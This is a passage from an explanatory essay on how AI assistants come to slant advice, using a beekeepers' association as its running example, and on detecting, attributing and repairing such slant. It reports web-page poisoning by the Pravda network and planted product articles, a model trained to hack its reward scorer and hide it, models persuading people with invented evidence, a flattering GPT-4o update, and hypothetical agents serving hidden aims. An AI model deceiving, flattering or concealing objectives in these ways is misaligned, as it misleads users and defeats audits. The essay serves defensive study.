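Outsiders without access to an assistant's instructions can also influence it by publishing pages for it to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in early 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than three million articles a year. Because the sites attracted few readers and were awkward to use, the group suggested that they might be intended for AI systems rather than people.

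NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Some answers cited the network's own pages, so at least those could be traced to it.

Other researchers found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of their answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. Most answers that referred to the sites warned that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the cause was a *data void*, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce and a search returns whatever is left, rather than successful manipulation.

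The two rates are hard to compare because the studies used different questions and chatbots. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the stories were true. This is a sensible way to test whether the network can reach chatbots at all, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary users will see its claims. Someone who asks a general question about the war in Ukraine will probably get an answer based on reporting from major news organisations. The network's claims are most likely to appear when someone asks about an obscure allegation that no reliable outlet has covered.

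The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as success. A data void explains why a chatbot relied on a bad page, but somebody still had to publish the page, and an organisation that publishes millions of pages will fill many voids. Neither study measured whether any user came to believe the claims. The evidence establishes that the network exists and that chatbots have sometimes cited it, but not that it has changed what AI systems learn in training or what the public believes.

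A commercial case from 2026 has a clearer cause. Yu and colleagues cite an investigation which found that paid services had published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that didn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Since there was no wristband, there were no genuine reviews of it, so the recommendations pointed to the planted articles as their source. If the services had promoted a real but mediocre wristband, investigators would have found it much harder to tell paid praise from honest praise.

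### Why attribution is harder than detection

People often remember a claim but forget where they heard it. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby and colleagues had participants read a list of names and told them that none of the people were famous. Participants tested straight away could use this to rule the names out. A day later, participants still recognised the names but had forgotten why, so they were more likely to mistake them for famous names than they were unfamiliar ones.

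Something similar could happen to an association that finds a slant in its handbook and asks 50 members why they prefer the newer treatment. Some will say everybody knows it works better. Others will remember hearing it from a neighbour, who may have heard it from the assistant. If each person in a chain names the right source 70% of the time, an investigator who has to follow four links will reach the origin only about 24% of the time. But the association can establish that the handbook is wrong by comparing it with the trials, without asking anybody.

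Honest error and intent can also produce the same text. For example, an assistant might call the older treatment "traditional but harsh" because its owner was bribed or because it has a latent bias toward new products. If both causes were equally likely to produce that phrase, someone who gave bribery a 10% probability before reading it should still do so afterwards. More examples of the same kind will strengthen the case that the assistant is slanted, but they won't show whether the slant is intentional.

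Several origins can act together, and then the question of who caused the slant may have no single answer. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to highlight recent innovations, while the newer treatment's manufacturer publishes flattering pages. The assistant exaggerates the treatment's advantage by these amounts:

| | No planted pages | Planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | 0 points | 1 point |
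| **Instruction** | 1 point | 4 points |

Removing only the instruction or only the pages reduces the exaggeration by 3 points. These reductions add up to 6 points, more than the total exaggeration of 4, because the instruction makes the assistant look for the kind of page the manufacturer has planted. A test that removes one thing at a time, like the Grok audit, can show which changes would help. To divide responsibility between the instruction and the pages, an investigator would also have to test the assistant with each alone and with neither.

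OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model more flattering. The company noticed the problem quickly because the change was large. If ten updates had each made the model slightly more agreeable, no single version would have been responsible.

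### Which evidence would reveal each origin

The beekeepers' assistant could have acquired its slant in any of four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Origin | Evidence that could reveal it | What could mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The owner chose to favour the newer treatment | The assistant's instructions, logs of who changed them, payments from the manufacturer | An innocent instruction may have an effect that nobody foresaw |
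| Outsiders supplied slanted material | Records of the pages the assistant retrieved, its training data, the ownership of the websites | Honest enthusiasts may have written similar pages |
| Training produced a latent bias | Comparison of versions from before and after each stage of training | Developers often change several things at once |
| An AI agent served its own aims | Audits for hidden objectives, and tests in which the slant would no longer serve the suspected aim | The agent may behave differently if it recognises a test |

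An investigator with enough access can narrow these down by elimination. The easiest test is to ask the same questions without the owner's instructions, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with individual guidelines. If the slant remains, the investigator can switch off web search or replace the retrieved pages with a balanced set. If it remains after both tests, it probably comes from training. But that doesn't show who was responsible, because the owner could have trained the assistant to favour the treatment, outsiders could have planted material in the training data, or the bias could have arisen by accident.

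Comparing the assistant with its competitors is less informative. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies slanted posts in largely similar ways when editing them, and suggested that overlapping internet training data might be why. If three assistants all favour the newer treatment, they may have learned to do so from the same pages. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the beekeepers' assistant is free of slant, or that one company copied another.

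Even complete access to the training data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these sequences, which contained no references to animals. The share of the time it named owls as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so the result doesn't show that any text can pass on any preference. But when a model learns from another of the same family, a person searching the training data for praise of the newer treatment might find none.

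In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether audits can find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the objective. The beekeepers have the same limited access as the fourth team, as does nearly everyone else outside the company that owns an assistant.

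The researchers had deliberately given the model this objective. There is no documented case of an AI agent corrupting a community's beliefs to serve its own aims, so this fourth origin remains hypothetical. The incident Simon analysed, in which many of about 1,200 agents came to share an untested belief, doesn't qualify because the agents misled one another by mistake. The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. A crude attempt would probably have attracted attention, as Grok's did, but a subtle one would look like latent bias to anyone who couldn't audit the agent.

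### Tracing a claim by its errors

When nobody remembers where a claim came from, the copies may still contain clues. Scholars of ancient texts usually have only copies of copies, because the author's original is lost, so they compare the copies' mistakes. Two manuscripts may share a correct word just because each scribe copied accurately. But if both leave out the same line or contain the same strange misspelling, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost manuscript that had the error. In the nineteenth century, the German scholar Karl Lachmann used this kind of reasoning to reconstruct features of a lost manuscript of the Roman poet Lucretius, including the number of lines on its pages.

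The beekeepers could apply the same method to their handbook. Suppose the assistant misspells a researcher's name and the handbook contains the same misspelling. If only one independent writer in 500 would make that mistake, but anyone copying from the assistant would keep it, the shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 500. An association that initially thought copying was 10% likely should now think it is about 98% likely. A shared opinion that the newer treatment is better is much weaker evidence. If 40% of independent writers hold that opinion anyway, it multiplies the odds by only 2.5, which raises the probability of copying from 10% to about 22%.

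Publishers sometimes plant such errors deliberately. Mapmakers have added streets and villages that don't exist so that they can recognise copies of their maps. In the 1930s an American company put an invented village called Agloe on its map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, the first company suspected copying, but Rand McNally could point to a real Agloe General Store at the spot. The store's owners had taken the name from the original map. As with the Brazilian aardvark, people had acted on an invention until it was partly true, so the name's appearance on another map no longer proved copying.

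A planted mark can also show that a text was copied without showing who copied it or how many times it was copied. In 2019 the song-lyrics website Genius reported that Google's search results contained lyrics from its pages. Genius had alternated straight and curly apostrophes in some songs so that the pattern, read as Morse code, spelled "Red Handed", and the pattern appeared in Google's results. Google replied that it licensed its lyrics from other companies. One of them, LyricFind, said it might have unknowingly taken Genius's text from another source.

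Shared errors don't show the direction of copying either. If the handbook and the assistant misspell the same name, the assistant may have learned the mistake from the handbook. Dates can sometimes settle this, and Wikipedia's edit histories supply them. An assistant's answers usually leave no public history, so the association would need saved copies of old answers to show where the error appeared first.

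The method works best on the distortions that are easiest to recognise. An invented mine, a nonexistent wristband or a misspelled name is unlikely to arise twice by chance. Biased framing is often less distinctive, because many people could independently decide to list the newer treatment first. The association could combine several weak clues, such as the order of the arguments, the choice of the same four studies and the omission of the same six. If each clue doubled the odds of copying and the clues were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds by about 1,000. But writers who favour the newer treatment for their own reasons will also tend to choose the studies that support it and leave out those that don't. The clues are therefore not independent, and the true figure could be much lower.

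## What protects a community and what repairs the damage

The beekeepers can act before they know why the assistant favours the newer treatment. They can target whichever link in the chain is easiest to break. No single measure has to work very well. If three measures each independently halve the chance that a different link holds, the whole chain becomes one eighth as likely.

### Telling the source to be accurate

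The simplest remedy at the source is to instruct the model to tell the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it for several minutes with an AI system that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

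Part of the improvement came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, although only 5.9% of its claims were false, down from 22.8%. It misled people mostly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they used another AI system to judge which claims were false.

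The beekeepers' assistant could follow such an instruction fully and still cite four real studies while omitting the other six. A rule against selection would have to go further, for example by requiring the assistant to report how many relevant studies it found and how many favoured each treatment. Members could then allow for the missing studies. Costello and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and it would fail if the assistant's search missed the unfavourable studies. It would also make answers longer, and Marchal and colleagues warn that people may ignore a complex explanation, or trust a system too much simply because it offers one.

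An instruction also protects readers only while the person writing it wants to protect them. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build in some resistance that a customer's instructions don't remove. But the theories in these experiments were overwhelmingly false, which gave GPT-5.2 a clear reason to object. A request to favour one of two good mite treatments might not trigger the same resistance.

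### Labels, warnings and disclosed motives

Labelling slanted answers as AI-generated doesn't seem to make readers discount them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read AI-written policy arguments, which the researchers attributed to an AI system, a human expert or nobody. The study had 1,601 American participants and appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. The arguments shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message. Earlier results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label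 attributed them to AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared such a label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it and hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

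People learned almost nothing new from the label, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked with an AI chatbot. The instructions, by contrast, revealed a motive. Psychologists who study persuasion have long argued that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to change their minds, and participants who had seen the instructions did report arguing back more.

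*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* suggests that a warning doesn't have to name the specific aim, though the previous trial might suggest it does. Some of its 3,208 American participants read a short note before talking with a persuasive chatbot. The note explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. In the second, the general note reduced it by 3.2 points, and a version that also said which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.5. The margins of error were more than 3 points either way, so the specific version could still be somewhat better. Both trials fit the idea that readers need to be told about a possible motive, which an AI label doesn't do.

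A similar note may not halve the effect of a slant for the beekeepers. The chatbots in these trials argued for a position over several exchanges, which gave people arguments to resist. An answer that gives the old treatment half a sentence gives them much less to resist. In the writing study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings about the assistant's bias had no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it.

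Disclosure also requires someone willing and able to make it. An owner who secretly takes a manufacturer's money will not announce it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. If the assistant's bias is latent, the owner has no purpose to report. The association can still publish a general warning without the owner's help, at almost no cost.

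### What members can do together

People already hold back some of what they come to believe. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After conversations against the theory, the share of participants who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations in its favour, the share rose by less than 9 points with any model. The researchers suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, this caution won't help the beekeepers much, because recommending a respectable mite treatment doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

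A second source would help them more, if it doesn't learn from the first. Another AI assistant may be a poor choice, since models from different companies tend to slant posts in similar ways. A bee inspector who sees hundreds of apiaries a year has evidence that the assistant lacks, and so does an association abroad that keeps its own colony records. Consulting them takes time and perhaps a fee. If the inspector starts taking advice from the same assistant, the protection disappears without any visible sign, so members should occasionally ask what the inspector's claims are based on.

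A written record of where claims came from would let newcomers see how many separate sources they are relying on. If the handbook noted "assistant, March 2026" beside its advice on mites, a reader would know not to count the handbook and the assistant as independent sources. This would take one line per entry. Marchal and colleagues propose more elaborate versions for AI agents, including signed records that follow a claim from one agent to the next and standardised logs of agents' requests to each other. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of human-vetted material kept by libraries, universities and similar bodies. The beekeepers' equivalent could be a shelf of original trial reports that members chose before they began using the assistant. Marchal and colleagues' proposals are untested, and they acknowledge that tracking authorship can expose people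 to surveillance. Even a perfect record would show only where a claim came from, and someone would still have to check whether it was true.

Pooled checking needs more organisation than money. Members save their answers, the secretary draws a random sample, and checkers compare each answer with the original trials and note which treatment any error favours. Replacing the treatments' names with A and B, as far as the text allows, keeps the checkers' preferences from affecting the result. At half an hour per answer, the 7,800 checks needed to detect the direction of a faint slant would take 3,900 hours, or about four hours per member. If the association already suspects the answers about choosing a treatment, checking 270 of them from each of two periods would take 270 hours in total. Members also have to let others read some of their conversations.

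They can save more work by testing the assistant directly. A member describes two treatments with identical made-up trial results, asks which is better, then swaps the names and asks again. An unbiased assistant should favour each name equally often. If it favours the newer product in 70% of the answers that express a preference, about 47 such answers are enough to detect the bias as reliably as before. The test won't detect a bias that affects only which studies the assistant retrieves, because the member supplies the trial results.

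The association can also run a trial that no hobbyist could run alone. If 1,000 members have ten hives each, and each member randomly assigns five hives to each treatment, the trial will measure the difference in winter survival to within about 1.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an exaggeration of 2 points, but not one of half a point. Every member would have to keep careful records for a full season. Mites also travel between neighbouring hives, which could hide part of a real difference, and uneven reporting could bias the result.

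### Outside audits and EU law

Outside auditors with access to an assistant's instructions, training data or internal workings can find things that community members can't. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's slant on abortion to a single guideline only because the company had published Grok's instructions. But giving auditors access means the developer has to reveal trade secrets or users' data to them, and an audit covers only the version they examined.

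Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. This kind of disclosure made no difference in the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who argue that the rules should also cover what a system is trying to do. They point to the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify sponsors and explain how they target people, but does not govern AI chatbots.

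Other duties in the AI Act are more relevant to the problem. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that these duties cover answers that are accurate but slanted. The Act doesn't clearly require providers to test for slant or disclose it, and its examples of systemic risk concern illegal, false or discriminatory content. Stricter rules cover systems *intended* to influence how people vote, which would exclude a latent bias.

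The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users. These companies must assess systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a court might not count slanted editing as such a risk, and they doubt that regulators can enforce the duties against large companies that oppose them. Both arguments are interpretations of the law, and they concede that more of it could apply if there were better evidence of an effect on opinion or voting. The beekeepers would still gain little, because an assistant that serves a few thousand hobbyists is far too small for the heaviest duties.

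### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

If the association finds and announces the slant, some members will still favour the newer treatment even if they accept the announcement. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, in which a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after someone has corrected it.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment, which uses a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later read that the liquids had not caused it. When asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions, they still tend to mention the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, this happens even when participants remember the correction,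 and even when researchers have warned them that false information tends to persist. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* gives one explanation, which is that memory keeps a claim whether or not it is true. When something reminds a person of the topic, the old claim also comes to mind and competes with the correction.

A false claim's influence after it is corrected may be small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected misinformation still had an average effect of r = –0.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Other estimates are several times larger. They also found that corrections work less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people heard it several times, or if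 the correction came late. Slow corruption by a trusted source meets all three conditions, so the beekeepers should expect a larger effect than average to remain.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether corrections work on scientific topics. Chan and Albarracín reported in 2023 that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from averaging studies of how far a correction reduces a false belief with studies of how much of the belief remains. Chan and Albarracín had counted the reduction as positive and the remaining belief as negative, so the two largely cancelled out. The research-methods blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost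 would suggest that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined figure as a measure of whether a correction outweighs what remains of the false claim. They agree that corrections have an effect, which they estimate at 0.39 standard deviations. The true effect may be smaller, because they also found signs that studies of ineffective corrections tend to go unpublished.

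Corrections seem to work better on misinformation invented by researchers than on real-world misinformation. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, analysed 65 tests and found a correlation between correction and belief of 0.48 for invented misinformation and 0.14 for real-world misinformation. Rebuttals after the fact (0.38) worked better than warnings in advance (0.16).

Costello and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result. After a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, the researchers told them that it might have lied, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, belief then fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. It may have fallen below that level because the correction also gave participants reasons to doubt the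 theory itself.

The two sets of findings are compatible because these participants had held their new belief for only a few minutes, had heard the case for it in one conversation, and immediately received a detailed, personal rebuttal. The researchers didn't report whether the improvement lasted. The beekeepers have heard the slant for several seasons, and most of what they heard was true, so there may be no false claims to rebut.

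They can still correct the selection by showing members all ten studies. This tells members how far to revise their view, which they couldn't learn from hearing only that the assistant was biased. It also explains why they came to prefer the newer treatment, and Walter and Murphy found that corrections appealing to coherence, meaning how well an account fits together, did especially well (0.55). The assistant's owner should send the correction too if possible, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the error. One announcement may not be enough, since *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that later "accuracy reminders" made the effects of a correction last longer.

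### Correcting the copies

By the time anyone corrects the assistant, the handbook and many members are repeating its advice, much as the fabricator's articles stayed online after Yu and colleagues withdrew it from their network of AI agents. The averaging model gives an idea of how much error the copies could sustain. Suppose members give the assistant a weight of 0.02 in each round, the handbook another 0.02 and independent evidence 0.06. The assistant and the handbook both exaggerate the newer treatment's advantage by 2 points. Members' beliefs then settle at these errors:

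| What the association or the owner corrects | Members' lasting error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 points |
| The assistant, which still takes half its answer from the handbook | 0.6 points |
| The assistant completely, but not the handbook | 0.4 points |
| Both | 0 points |

Correcting only the source removes at most half the error in this example. The rest lasts as long as the handbook does, and a developer who retrains the assistant on the uncorrected handbook may bring back some of the slant. Members who repeat the advice also delay recovery, though in the model their error eventually fades if nothing renews it.

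Repair therefore has to start with a list of copies. The handbook is easy to change, but old printed editions, forum posts and newsletters from neighbouring clubs are not. If entries name their source and date, the association can search for those that came from the assistant. Otherwise it has to look for shared phrases or the same four studies. Where it can't change a copy, it can add a note and ask the site's owner to link to the correction. Deleting old posts would remove the evidence of how the error spread. Marchal and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers publicly log important model updates and retractions of false outputs, so that people who relied on the old answers can find out.

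### The cost of distrust

After such an episode, members may decide to stop believing anything the assistant says. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move both towards conspiracy theories and away from them. Lower trust would presumably make people harder to persuade with true arguments as well as false ones.

Suppose the assistant is right on 97 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a member's own judgement is right on 70, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds that the assistant is right are (97/3)/(70/30), or about 14 to 1. If she always follows it, she gets 97 right. After the scandal over mite treatments, she treats it as only 60% reliable. That is less than her own 70%, so she follows her own judgement whenever they disagree and gets 70 right, the same as if she had stopped using the assistant.

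Milder distrust can also do harm. If she treats the assistant as 80% reliable, she will still follow it when they disagree, but she'll be only 63% sure that it is right, when she should be 93% sure. If a neighbour who is right 65% of the time then shares her first guess, she will go back to that guess, even though the assistant would still be right about 88% of the time in such cases.

The short warning about AI persuasion may avoid this problem, since it had no significant effect on participants' general trust in AI. But the trial didn't test whether people who had read it also resisted accurate information. Disclosing a chatbot's intent had a clearer side effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, where participants judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it. A public health agency that used a chatbot honestly might meet the same reaction.

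The member can do better by limiting her distrust to the topic where the association found the slant. Suppose two of the assistant's three errors fall among five questions about choosing a treatment. If she uses her own judgement on those five and follows the assistant on the other 95, she will average 97.5 right answers, only half an answer more than if she trusted it completely. If she instead takes the five questions to an independent source that is right 90% of the time, she will average 98.5.
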